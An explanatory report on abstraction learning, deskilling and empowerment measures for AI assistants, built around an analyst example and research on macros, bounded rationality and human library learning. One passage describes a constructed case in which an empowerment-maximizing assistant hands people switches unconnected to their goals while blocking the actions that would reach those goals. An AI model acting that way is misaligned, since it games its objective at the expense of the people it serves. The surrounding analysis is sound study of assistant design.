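# Abstraction learning and deskilling when people work with an assistant

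## The question and the ideas it needs

In abstraction learning, people turn steps they have carried out many times into units they can reuse whole. A cook has learned an abstraction when they think of making a white sauce rather than of melting butter, stirring in flour and whisking in milk. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had. Both are relevant when people work with an AI assistant, because it can provide a working procedure in seconds, which may leave them no reason to work it out themselves.

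For example, an analyst at a retail chain might do nearly all of their work with five operations on tables: selecting rows, joining two tables, adding up a column by group, dividing one column by another, and sorting. The requests vary from day to day, but the same combinations of operations recur. To compare this year's sales with last year's, the analyst drops returned goods, joins the sales table to the list of shops, adds up sales by region, repeats these steps for the previous year, and divides. The analyst does this several times a week, with small changes.

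Suppose the analyst works with one of two assistants, a supplier or a tutor. The supplier writes the whole comparison as a procedure called "compare years", and the analyst types the name to get the table. The tutor points out that the last six requests had something in common, asks which steps stayed the same and which changed, and leaves the analyst to write the procedure and fix it when it breaks. In the first week, the analyst gets far more done with the supplier.

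Which assistant has increased what the analyst can do, and over what period?

### Abstractions, supplied and owned

In this report, an abstraction is a reusable unit that stands for several steps or cases, so that a person can plan with it as if it were one step. For example, an analyst who has the abstraction "compare years" can think "compare years, then sort" without going through the joins and sums. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much like the analyst's. People build geometric patterns from a few basic shapes and seven operations, and they can save anything they make along the way as a "helper" for later patterns. A saved helper behaves exactly like a basic shape, so people can build new helpers out of old ones.

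A person's library is the set of abstractions they can use at a given time. The analyst's library might contain "compare years" and "rank shops" on Monday, and also "flag odd weeks" by Friday. Each abstraction gives the analyst another option, which is a course of action with one or more steps that they can choose to take.

A list of the library's contents doesn't show how well the analyst has mastered each entry. A supplied macro is an abstraction that the assistant makes and hands over ready to use, like the supplier's "compare years". An own abstraction is one that the person can use, rebuild and adapt without the assistant, like a "compare years" that the analyst could write again from a blank page. Both normally produce the same table, so nobody could tell them apart in everyday use. But if the company moves from twelve calendar months to thirteen four-week periods, the totals come out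 wrong. An analyst with an own abstraction finds the step that assumes twelve months and changes it, while an analyst with only a supplied macro has to go back to the supplier, if they notice the error at all.

The abstraction is the analyst's own if the analyst can now rebuild and alter the procedure alone, even if the tutor suggested half of the steps. Having written the procedure unaided three years ago is not enough if the analyst can no longer follow it.

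### Counting what a person can do

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far a person's actions can determine what happens. A bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Three such choices pick out one item from eight, so an analyst who can reliably deliver any one of eight different reports by the deadline has three bits of empowerment. Sixteen possible reports would give the analyst four bits, and thirty-two would give five. A person whose actions make no difference that they can perceive has zero bits.

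The word "reliably" matters. If half of the analyst's procedures crash unpredictably, eight names on a menu amount to less than three bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option open. They reach that answer without imagining their whole future with and without it. Empowerment is an attractive measure for anyone building an assistant because they can compute it without knowing what the person wants.

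Because of that same feature, the count also includes outcomes that nobody wants. An assistant that let the analyst choose any of 64 background colors for each report would add six bits, twice the three bits that come from the eight reports themselves. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore prefer to measure power by the goals a person can attain. In the simplest case the two measures agree, since a person who can attain any of eight goals with certainty also scores three bits. They differ when a person could change many things but could care about only a few of them.

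People also fall short of what their tools allow. Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, memory and attention permit. An analyst with twenty minutes before a meeting takes the first procedure that gives a serviceable answer. Modelers often represent this with a single number, the rationality parameter β, which measures how reliably the modeled person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and mistakes become rarer as β rises. The standard empowerment measure has no such parameter. It scores the best use that anyone could make of the available actions, so a menu of two hundred macros scores higher than a menu of twenty even if the analyst can't find the right one in it.

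### Fixed and changing skill

A person's capacity is what they can do by their own skill, and models of assistance differ on whether it can change. In a static capacity model, it stays the same whatever the assistant does. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to study assistants for programmers. The model describes the situation at each moment only by the text of the program so far, so it can represent the program growing and improving but cannot represent a change in the programmer.

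In a developmental capacity model, skill changes with practice, teaching and disuse. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which studies coaching for drone racing, models the learner with a hidden skill level that can change after each success or failure. A higher level means a higher β, so the simulated learner makes fewer mistakes. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), skill grows with the tasks a person does alone and decays with those they delegate. Delegating a task today therefore affects both today's output and the skill behind later output.

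The two kinds of model differ in what they include, but not necessarily in the formula for empowerment, which could be computed in bits in either. In a model that includes the analyst's skill, an assistant can raise or lower that skill, whereas in a model that omits it, a lesson counts only as a slow way of producing a report.

Observers of real people face a similar choice between measuring assisted and unassisted performance. Assisted performance is how well a person does while the assistant is available, such as the analyst's output on a normal working day, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it, such as during an outage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) ties this to an older distinction in the science of learning between performance, which can be observed during practice, and learning, which is the change that survives a delay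 and a change of conditions. By that standard, an hour's outage is a weak test. A better test would wait some weeks, take the assistant away, and give the analyst a request slightly different from any before. The information scientist Kevin Crowston, interviewed in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), describes people who perform at a high level because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

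An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the analyst can initially deliver four different reports on demand, which is two bits. The supplier immediately raises this to sixteen. The tutor adds nothing in the first week, but after six months the analyst has turned the lessons into their own abstractions and can deliver eight.

| When someone counts | Analyst with the supplier | Analyst with the tutor |
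|---|---|---|
| First week, assistant available | 16 reports (4 bits) | 4 reports (2 bits) |
| After six months, assistant available | 16 reports (4 bits) | 8 reports (3 bits) |
| After six months, assistant unavailable | 4 reports (2 bits) | 8 reports (3 bits) |

Waiting longer does not by itself favor the tutor, because the supplier is still ahead after six months if the analyst is tested with the assistant switched on. The tutor is ahead only when the assistant is removed. A static capacity model could not produce the tutor's eight reports, because it assumes the analyst stays at four even after six months of lessons.

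### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The table still needs a baseline, the alternative course of events against which one measures an assistant's effect. The obvious baseline is the analyst on the day before the assistant arrived, with four reports. Against that baseline, the supplier has done no harm to the analyst's own skill, and the tutor has added one bit. But an analyst who puts the same operations together several times a week might well have noticed the pattern without an assistant. If six months of ordinary work would have brought the analyst to eight reports, then against that baseline the supplier has left the analyst with one bit less unassisted empowerment, and the tutor has added none. Credit, the part of a change that one attributes to the assistant, therefore depends on the baseline, even when the analyst's actual skill is the same.

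The analyst with the supplier can still do everything they could do at the start, but has not acquired a skill they would otherwise have acquired. This is skill non-formation. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person once had. It would have occurred if the analyst had stopped doing even the four old reports by hand and, after six months, could manage only two of them alone.

Deskilling and skill non-formation need different evidence. One can detect deskilling by comparing a person's current skill with their past skill, provided somebody tested them before the decline. Detecting skill non-formation requires knowing what skill the person would have developed without the assistant, which in practice means comparing them with similar people who worked without it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses the term "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a skill and conjectures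 that it is less visible than deskilling, because an assessment that assumes the trainee once had the skill shows no decline. The conjecture seems reasonable for offices too. A manager would notice if a senior analyst became slow at joins, but would see no change in a junior analyst who had never done one.

The same person can be exposed to both. Fan treats skill as already formed or still forming within a particular domain, so an analyst with ten years of spreadsheet experience is a beginner again when they first open a statistics package.

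### What the choice of measure does to the assistant

An assistant meant to increase human empowerment needs an objective to maximize, and two different choices of objective roughly produce the supplier and the tutor. Ellis and colleagues train their assistant to write the stretches of code that are easy to predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They give helper functions as one example of empowering help. This assistant is a kind of supplier, and it gets no reward for anything the programmer learns. Wang and colleagues score their coach by how well the learner would do if the coaching stopped at that moment, so the coach can be rewarded for withholding help even when help would improve the current lap.

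An assistant that nobody would want can also score well on a measure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which an assistant that maximizes empowerment gives the person a board of switches unconnected to any goal they might have, and blocks the actions that would have let them reach every one of those goals. The switches are like the 64 background colors in the earlier example, except that here the person would lose the reports in exchange for them.

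Counting goals instead of outcomes removes that problem but does not by itself give the tutor proper credit. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes future power, weighted against present power by a number that somebody has to choose, and this number takes the place of the period in the analyst's question. They expect an assistant guided by the measure to teach people useful skills, though they offer this as an intuition without deriving it. Making people less dependent on the assistant takes a further adjustment, such as forcing it to plan as if it might one day start behaving at random, because an assistant that expects always to be present has no reason to take the bottom row of the table into account.

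Other designers try to have both. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes assistance that balances immediate safety and performance against steering people into situations where they can learn. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for assistants, counts encouraging learning as support for human agency and links it to empowerment. An assistant does well on that part if it gives real help without giving away the answer, so the supplier would fail. But the simulated user in those tests, usually a student, has asked for guidance rather than the answer, while the analyst may have asked for a table by four o'clock.

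That is the strongest argument for the supplier. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it. An analyst who plans to move into management next year could reflect carefully and still choose the supplier, and it is hard to see what an assistant would gain by insisting on lessons. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve.

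Reflection is difficult because of the evidence available to the analyst. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people rely more on the AI whenever its work looks better than their own, and in the first week the supplier's work looks much better. The effect on the analyst's own skill comes later and stays hidden as long as the assistant is running. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes the same problem from the side of users who want to build a skill and must judge for themselves whether the help they accept leaves them enough practice.

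## What an abstraction is worth to a person with limited capacity

The supplier and the tutor both add abstractions to the analyst's library, so the credit each deserves depends partly on what an abstraction is worth. People can consider only a few courses of action before they have to pick one, and an abstraction changes which few they need to consider. It would be worth nothing to someone who could weigh every possible course of action at once, because that person could always find the right sequence of basic operations.

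### How a macro shortens a search

Suppose the analyst has four operations (selecting rows, joining tables, adding up by group and dividing) and wants regional sales totals for two years. The task takes six steps, three for each year: drop the returned goods, join the list of shops and add up by region. If the analyst has no idea which operation comes next, there are four choices at each step and 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences.

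If a macro called "regional totals" is added to carry out the three steps at once, the menu grows to five items, but the analyst only has to choose twice, so there are 5² = 25 sequences to consider.

The saving depends on how well the macro fits the task. If the macro is never useful in a six-step task, the analyst still has to make six choices, but from five items instead of four. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, almost four times as many as without the macro.

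| Task | Items on the menu | Choices to make | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No macro available | 4 | 6 | 4,096 |
| Macro fits twice | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Macro fits once | 5 | 4 | 625 |
| Macro never fits | 5 | 6 | 15,625 |

If every task were either a perfect fit or no fit at all, the macro would have to fit about 74% of them to reduce the average number of sequences. Adding other macros to the menu also reduces the gain. With a macro that fits twice, the search returns to 4,096 sequences when the menu reaches 64 items, since 64² = 4,096. With one that fits only once, it does so at eight items, since 8⁴ is also 4,096. A library can therefore be large if its macros are long and fit well, but if they are short or rarely useful, it soon adds more sequences to the search than it removes.

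Early AI researchers called such a unit a "macro-operator". Korf's *Macro-Operators* (1985) defines it as a sequence of a problem's primitive operators, and recommends the technique for problems such as Rubik's Cube, where reaching one subgoal tends to undo another. Korf also applied it to the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. A table of 35 macros is enough to reach a given arrangement from any solvable starting position, because each macro puts one more tile in place, restores the tiles already placed, and ignores the rest. In Iba's *A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-Operators*, a program called Maclearn builds new macros from old ones, much as people build helpers from other helpers in the pattern-making task of Hernandez Cano and colleagues.

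Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, has a more flexible version of the macro-operator, called an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh defined an option in 1999 as three things: the situations in which it can start, a rule for what to do while it runs, and a condition for stopping. An option can respond to what happens along the way, whereas a macro-operator runs the same steps every time. For example, "Keep joining tables until every shop has a region" is an option that the analyst can't write as a fixed list of steps. A basic action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a planner can choose among long and short options in the same way. As in the arithmetic above, options reduce the number of decisions but add to the choices at each one.

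### The utility problem

Programs that learned macros soon ran into the problem in the bottom row of the table. The designers of an early robot planner had warned in 1972 of the "danger of being swamped by the ever-increasing repertoire of stored plans" (quoted in Kennedy and De Jong, 2003, *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*). This became known as the utility problem, in which learning more can make a system slower even when each thing it learns is correct.

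One response to limited capacity is to learn fewer abstractions. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, built a problem solver that saved a fragment of a plan only if the fragment came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. Minton's later system, PRODIGY, learned rules for choosing between operations. According to *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987), such a rule is worth keeping only if applying it saves more work in total than testing whether it applies requires. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, a review of Minton's book on the system, PRODIGY typically kept about 20% of the rules it generated, and with those it solved problems two to three times faster. In one set of problems, it estimated that 69 rules would be useful, but only 19 were.

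Zito-Wolf also points out that rules and macros save effort in different ways. A macro makes the search shallower by covering several steps at once, while a rule makes it narrower by removing choices at each step. If a colleague tells the analyst never to divide before adding up, the analyst has no new procedure but has fewer sequences to try.

Soar, a problem-solving program designed as a model of general intelligence, set itself a subgoal when its rules didn't determine the next move. If it then found a move, it stored a new rule, called a "chunk", that would give the answer directly next time. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) showed that chunks could do the same job as Korf's macros. Soar needed 61 chunks for the Eight Puzzle. It would have needed 170 if each chunk had served in only one macro, but many chunks learned for one tile also worked for others, for example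 after a rotation of the board. Soar was too slow to find all the solutions alone, so a user told it which move to try first at each point. Soar still had to search until it had confirmed that the move worked, and it built the chunk from that search.

Chunks can slow a system down, which the count of sequences leaves out. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured Soar before and after chunking on eight tasks. Chunking cut the number of actions in all eight, by a factor of between 5 and 14, but total time went up in four of them. The worst was a magic-square puzzle, where Soar needed less than a sixth as many actions but each one took 25 times as long, so the whole task took four times as long. Soar had learned only five chunks. The slowdown came from checking whether a single chunk matched the situation,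 which could involve trying a huge number of combinations. Such cases were rare. Tambe and colleagues found only these four among several dozen tasks.

Kennedy and De Jong found that in long runs on three kinds of problem, Soar went on to use only 46% to 58% of the chunks it learned.

These figures don't transfer directly to people, who recognize familiar situations quite differently from how a program matches rules. But an analyst given a library of macros still has both kinds of extra work, considering more names at each step and working out whether each plausible macro applies. For example, the analyst may need to know whether "regional totals" leaves out returned goods or whether they have to be removed first. Someone who wrote the macro probably knows, but someone who received it may have to open it and read it, which takes some of the time the macro was supposed to save.

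### Choosing as a departure from habit

So far the analyst has treated every item on the menu as equally likely to be right. People's habits and expectations make some choices easier than others, and the information-theoretic account of bounded rationality quantifies this difference.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive a measure of decision effort from a simple model of search. A person draws candidate actions at random, in proportion to how promising each one seemed beforehand, until an acceptable one turns up. If the acceptable actions have a combined probability of p, this takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the measure to meet three conditions: it should change smoothly with p, it should be higher for less likely targets, and the effort of narrowing a search in two stages should add up to the effort of doing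 it in one. Only a logarithm meets all three, so the effort is proportional to log(1/p). With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

For the earlier counts, finding one sequence among 4,096 takes 12 bits, one among 25 takes about 4.6, and one among 15,625 takes about 13.9.

The same formula gives the value of a good habit. Suppose the analyst has eight actions to choose from and only one is right. The default policy is the analyst's probability of choosing each action before thinking about the problem.

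| Default policy | Weight on the right action | Average draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equally likely | 1/8 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Half the weight on the right action | 1/2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Half the weight on a wrong action, the rest spread evenly over the other seven | 1/14 | 14 | about 3.8 bits |

A good default saves two bits and a bad one adds about 0.8, so favoring one action helps on average if that action is right more than about 29% of the time. This threshold is low partly because of the unit. Measured in draws, a good default saves six and a bad one adds six, so the favored action has to be right more than half the time. Similarly, the macro has to fit only about 21% of tasks to shorten the average search when measured in bits, but 74% when measured in sequences. Bits are logarithmic, so they give less weight to the occasional very long search, which may matter to an analyst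 with a deadline.

The analyst's default also affects how much the size of the menu matters. The figure of 15,625 applies when the analyst considers the macro as readily as any basic operation. If the default gave the macro a weight of only 5% at each step, a task it doesn't suit would take about 12.4 bits, barely above the original 12, and a task it fits twice would take only about 8.6. A long menu does much less harm to a person who has a fair idea of when each item is useful.

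### The trade-off and its symbols

A person doesn't have to keep searching until they are certain. They can stop early and accept a greater chance of a mistake. The theory represents the best compromise as the choice of probabilities p(a) that maximizes

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p₀(a)]

In this formula, a is an action and Σ sums over all the available actions. U(a) is the action's utility, which measures how good its result is. p₀(a) is the probability of the action under the default policy, and p(a) is its probability after the person has thought about it. The first sum is the expected utility, which is the average utility of the person's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the considered choice departs from the default. It is zero if the person sticks to the default. If the person becomes certain of one action, it equals log(1/p₀)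 for that action, which is the cost in the table.

Each unit of information a person uses reduces their net utility by 1/β, where β is the rationality parameter. If the right action has a utility of 1 and each bit reduces that by 0.2, being certain of the right action leaves a net gain of 0.4 under the even default, 0.8 under the good default and 0.24 under the bad one.

The best compromise has a simple form:

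p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each action starts with its default weight, and the formula raises that weight more steeply the better the action is. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best action. At β = 0 the person follows the default whatever the consequences, and chooses completely at random only if the default is even. A low β therefore does little damage to someone with excellent habits.

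### Why limited capacity leads to abstraction

A default that works well for one task may be poor for another. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which default is best for someone who faces many tasks. The answer is the person's own average behavior: the probability of each action, averaged over the tasks in proportion to how often they come up. With that default, the quantity to maximize becomes

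E[U] − (1/β) I(W; A)

E[U] is the expected utility over all tasks. W is the situation the person is in, A is the action they take, and I(W; A) is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much an observer could learn about the situation from the action. It is high if the person responds differently to every situation and zero if they always respond the same way. Engineers know this problem from rate-distortion theory, which deals with how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. Here the message is the situation, and an error is an action that suits it badly.

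Genewein and Braun illustrate the trade-off with two equally common tasks and four possible actions. Two actions are specialized, each earning 1 in its own task and 0 in the other. A third earns 0.7 in both tasks, and the fourth earns nothing in either. At β = 100, the modeled decision-maker uses the right specialized action every time and earns 1. At β = 1, it uses the shared action in both tasks and earns 0.7.

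One can check this by hand, using natural logarithms as they do. Telling two equally likely tasks apart perfectly takes 0.69 units of information. At β = 100, this lowers the value of the specialized actions by about 0.007, to 0.993, which is still well above 0.7. At β = 1, it lowers their value by 0.69, to 0.31. A decision-maker who tells the tasks apart less carefully, and sometimes picks the wrong specialized action, can get a net value of up to 0.62. The shared action keeps its full value of 0.7 because it doesn't require telling the tasks apart.

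The change is abrupt and comes where 1/β is about 0.55, or β about 1.8. Just before it, the decision-maker picks the right specialized action about 86% of the time, for an average reward of 0.86 before subtracting effort. Switching to the shared action lowers that reward by 0.16, and makes sense only because the effort of distinguishing the tasks has grown to equal that difference.

This is the basis for Genewein and Braun's claim that abstraction results from limited capacity. On their account, a person who lacks the capacity to tell two situations apart responds to both in the same way, and so groups them without the extra work of comparison that abstraction was traditionally thought to require. The shared response is an abstraction over cases, whereas "regional totals" is an abstraction over steps, but in both the person gives up some detail to have less to decide.

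The claim needs a small qualification. In Genewein and Braun's second example, the actions are patterns on a three-by-three grid, and three tasks reward different patterns. Even at β = 10, where capacity is ample, the decision-maker uses the same patterns for two of the tasks, because some patterns are the best possible in both. Accepting a worse action so that tasks can share it is worthwhile only when capacity is limited. At β = 0.1, the decision-maker does this and uses one set of patterns for all three tasks.

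### Abstractions at several levels

*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) extends the theory to cases with more than one level. Its first example is a shop that recommends a product after each purchase. The ideal product for that purchase earns 3, the best seller in its category earns 2.2, and the best seller in a broader category earns 1.6. At β = 1.3, the system recommends the category's best seller after most purchases. As β rises from zero, the recommendations move from the broadest level to the most specific in a few sudden jumps, and the same set of recommendations stays in use between jumps. The groups of purchases follow from the payoffs and are not specified in advance, so two purchases belong together if the same recommendation works for both.

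A second example splits a decision into two stages, much as a general practitioner sends a patient to a specialist who makes the exact diagnosis. Genewein and colleagues describe the benefit as reuse. The work of narrowing down the possibilities happens once, and the result is stored in the first stage for later decisions. The quantity to maximize now has two prices:

E[U] − (1/β₁) I(W; X) − (1/β₃) I(W; A | X)

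X is the group chosen in the first stage. The middle term accounts for the effort of choosing the group, and the last term accounts for the effort of choosing an action within it.

The example has six types of disease, each with its own best treatment, so choosing correctly takes about 2.6 bits. Suppose no single decision-maker can handle more than 1.58 bits, which is enough to tell three things apart. A decision-maker working alone will often choose a second-best treatment. If the work is split into two stages, the first can pick one of three groups and the second can pick between the two diseases in that group, so every treatment is correct. The analyst similarly picks "compare years" from a short list, then decides which years and which regions.

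The best grouping depends on which cases are common. When all the diseases are equally common and the budget for tests is small, the best first stage has one group for heart disease and one for each of two lung diseases. When heart disease becomes more common, the best first stage separates its two types and puts the lung diseases together. Similarly, a library that suited the analyst's requests last year may group this year's badly if different requests have become common.

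In this model, the work moves to whichever stage takes less effort, so both stages stay in use only if choosing a group is the easier step and the number of groups is limited. When Genewein and colleagues allow six groups instead of three, the second stage is no longer needed. Similarly, if the supplier provided a separate macro for every request, the analyst's whole job could become picking the right name, which would be an improvement by the standard of this formula.

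They found these solutions by repeated calculation and have no proof that the solutions are the best possible. They note that mutual information is only a lower limit on the effort any real system needs, so the theory can't be used to predict how long a particular person would take to make a particular choice.

### The maker of the abstraction

The formulas include the default policy p₀ and a penalty for departing from it, but not where the default came from. If the supplier's macro and the tutor's lessons leave the analyst with the same habits, the analyst's choices require the same number of bits in either case, and the two assistants have provided equal value by this measure. Genewein and Braun acknowledge part of this gap, noting that their framework does not count the work of finding the best default. So the older view that abstraction is hard work could still be right about making abstractions,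 even if using them saves effort.

β never changes either, which makes this a static capacity model, and the tasks and their payoffs also stay the same. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the upper levels of a hierarchy might carry over to new but similar tasks, and leave the question to future work. For the analyst, that question arises when the company moves to thirteen four-week periods. A habit of reaching for "compare years" used to put half the weight on the right action, and now puts it on a wrong one, so the cost of choosing well goes from 1 bit to about 3.8. The increase is the same whoever wrote the macro. The theory has no term for whether the analyst could repair the procedure alone, or write the next one, say "compare quarters".

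## How people build their own abstractions

An analyst who can write "compare quarters" without help has usually handled several similar requests, noticed that part of the work was the same each time, kept it, and used it in something larger. Psychologists study this process by recording every step people take as they solve puzzles.

In the Pattern Builder Task, Hernandez Cano and colleagues' puzzle, a participant sees a target pattern on a ten-by-ten grid and rebuilds it on an empty canvas. The basic shapes include lines, a diagonal and the outline of a square, and the operations include adding, subtracting, inverting and reflecting. Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* how to build a thick cross. The participant reflects a horizontal line and adds the reflection to the original, which makes a line two cells thick. They then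 reflect the thick line along the diagonal to make a vertical one, and add the two thick lines to complete the cross. This takes four steps, or two if the participant has already saved the thick horizontal line as a helper.

The participant could save the thick line, the whole cross, both or neither, without knowing what the next target will be.

### Which parts are worth keeping

Computer scientists call this problem library learning. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a program that alternates between solving tasks and a "sleep" phase, in which it turns pieces of its solutions into new abstractions. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present a program called Stitch that finds abstractions of similar quality thousands of times faster. Both look for abstractions that make the existing solutions as short as possible. The usual measure is compression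 utility:

CU(H) = Σ |h| · occ(h)

H is the library, h is one helper in it, |h| is the helper's size, and occ(h) is the number of solutions that contain it. A very specific helper is large but rarely fits, while a very general one fits nearly everywhere but saves little each time.

Suppose the analyst has handled six requests. All six began with the same two operations, dropping returned goods and joining the list of shops. Five then added up by region, which makes the three-operation "regional totals". Two were full year-on-year comparisons, which take seven operations.

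| Candidate helper | Size | Past requests containing it | Compression utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop returns and join shops | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Regional totals | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Compare years | 7 | 2 | 14 |

If the analyst can save only one, "regional totals" is the best choice by a small margin. Saving both "regional totals" and "compare years" gives 23 rather than 29, because the formula doesn't count "regional totals" again in the two requests that "compare years" already covers.

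An abstraction can also have blanks. Bowers and colleagues give three arithmetic expressions that look different but all contain 3 plus a product of two things. One abstraction with two blanks fits all three. The analyst's "compare years" would have blanks for the years.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing a single best helper is NP-complete, even when every solution is a flat list of symbols. No known algorithm solves every large case of such a problem quickly, so people presumably rely on shortcuts.

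### Past tasks and expected tasks

The table scores helpers on requests the analyst has already finished, when a helper can no longer save any work on them. Hernandez Cano and colleagues call this retrospective compression. Their alternative, prospective compression, chooses the library with the highest expected utility over all the tasks, including those still to come:

maximize E[CU(H, P\*) | tasks so far]

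P\* is the full set of solutions, past and future, and E is the average over what the person thinks the future might hold.

Suppose the analyst thinks the next six requests are equally likely to resemble the last six or, because the financial year is ending, to consist of four comparisons and two other requests for regional totals. The analyst then expects three more comparisons and 5.5 more requests that contain regional totals. Over all twelve requests, "compare years" has an expected utility of 7 × 5 = 35, and "regional totals" has 3 × 10.5 = 31.5. The order has reversed because the analyst used knowledge of the calendar that isn't in the past requests.

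### The Pattern Builder experiments

Hernandez Cano and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 30 participants recruited online, to find out which kind of compression better describes people. Everyone in an experiment built the same targets in the same order, with no time limit.

In the chain experiment, most of the 14 targets were changed versions of earlier ones. For example, the second was the thick cross plus a square outline, and the third was the second inverted. Saving finished targets works well here, so people can choose what to save by looking only at what they have already made.

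The shared-part experiment had 16 targets in groups of four. Each group had a hidden part, which the four targets combined with a basic shape in four different ways: adding the shape, subtracting it, keeping only the overlap, or inverting the part before adding the shape. The researchers designed the targets so that none offered a shortcut to another in its group, which made the part worth saving but not the finished targets. Suppose the part has size 5 and each target has size 7. After one target, the finished pattern scores 7 and the part scores 5. Over the whole group, the part scores 20 because all four targets use it, while the finished pattern still scores 7. A participant who expects more targets with the same part will therefore save it immediately.

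| | Chain experiment | Shared-part experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets built correctly | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Helpers saved per target | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Steps participants took per target | 3.93 | 4.51 |
| Length in raw operations | 8.64 | 9.56 |

All but two of the 60 participants saved at least one helper. The targets got longer in raw operations as each experiment went on, but the number of steps people took stayed at around three to five.

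Zhao, Sansone and colleagues give more detail on what appears to be the same chain experiment. People used helpers in 21% of steps on the first target and 87% on the last. Among people who saved helpers, the share who saved the finished target rose from about 51% in the first half to 79% in the second, which was the right habit for that sequence. The targets came in a fixed order and got harder, so the growing use of helpers could be due to practice, difficulty or both.

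The researchers mainly compared people with six computer models. Three models couldn't finish both sequences. One of these had no library, one saved only finished solutions, and one saved parts at random. The other three were a retrospective algorithm similar to DreamCoder and two versions of a language model, one with access to earlier targets. The researchers scored the helpers from both people and models by their compression utility on all the targets, including those still to come.

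In the chain experiment, both people and the retrospective algorithm came close to the best library available with hindsight. In the shared-part experiment, people again came close to the best library, and their helpers worked better across the whole set of tasks than those from the retrospective algorithm or either version of the language model. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions with future tasks in mind.

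The evidence for foresight is suggestive but indirect. The researchers didn't build a model that predicts future tasks, so they infer foresight from the failure of the alternatives they tried. People might create the same helpers without any prediction if they generally prefer parts they can use often. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, found such a preference in a game in which people write short programs to steer a robot. In one task, two programs each had 13 instructions. The more popular one made the robot take 18 actions instead of 15, but it used its one subroutine three times rather than twice, so neither program length nor the number of actions explains the choice.

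The researchers built the "human" library in the comparison from the helpers that participants saved most often at each point. This pooling filters out individual mistakes, so a typical participant's own library may have been worse. The researchers pooled the language model's helpers in the same way, but they used GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, chosen as the smallest version that could do the task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about stronger models.

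Part of the gap between 3.93 and 8.64 steps would exist even if nobody had saved any helpers. The raw step counts come from writing out an algorithm's solutions in full, and no group of people worked without helpers. Participants could also reuse any earlier step within the same target without saving it. The thick cross, for example, takes four steps by the route described earlier but six operations when that route is written out in full, because the thick line appears twice.

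The number of people behind the results is also uncertain. The main text lists 30 in each experiment, but an appendix lists 26 and 25 after exclusions. A helper in this task is also simpler than a procedure like "compare years", because it is a fixed picture with no blanks to fill in.

### The order of the examples

The concepts a person has already stored affect what they can discover next. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023) tested this in four experiments with 570 people. Participants watched a "magic egg" with stripes and spots change the length of a segmented stick by touching it. The rule was to multiply the number of segments by the number of stripes and then subtract the number of spots, so an egg with two stripes and one spot turned three segments into five.

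Everyone saw six examples in two sets of three and wrote down a guess after each set. One group first saw three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then three in which both features mattered. Another group saw the same sets in the opposite order. By the end, both groups had all six examples on the screen.

Of the people who saw the simple examples first, 37.8% stated the correct rule, compared with 6% of those who saw the mixed examples first. In the simple-first group, 79% of those who worked out from the first set that one feature multiplies went on to find the whole rule.

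After three examples, 89% of the mixed-first group wrote complicated guesses, such as one rule for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with fewer. When they later saw the simple examples, half of those people kept their guess or made it more complicated.

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley explain this with a model that stores promising concepts along with their parts and treats them as basic elements in later searches. A similar model without this storage couldn't reproduce the effect of order.

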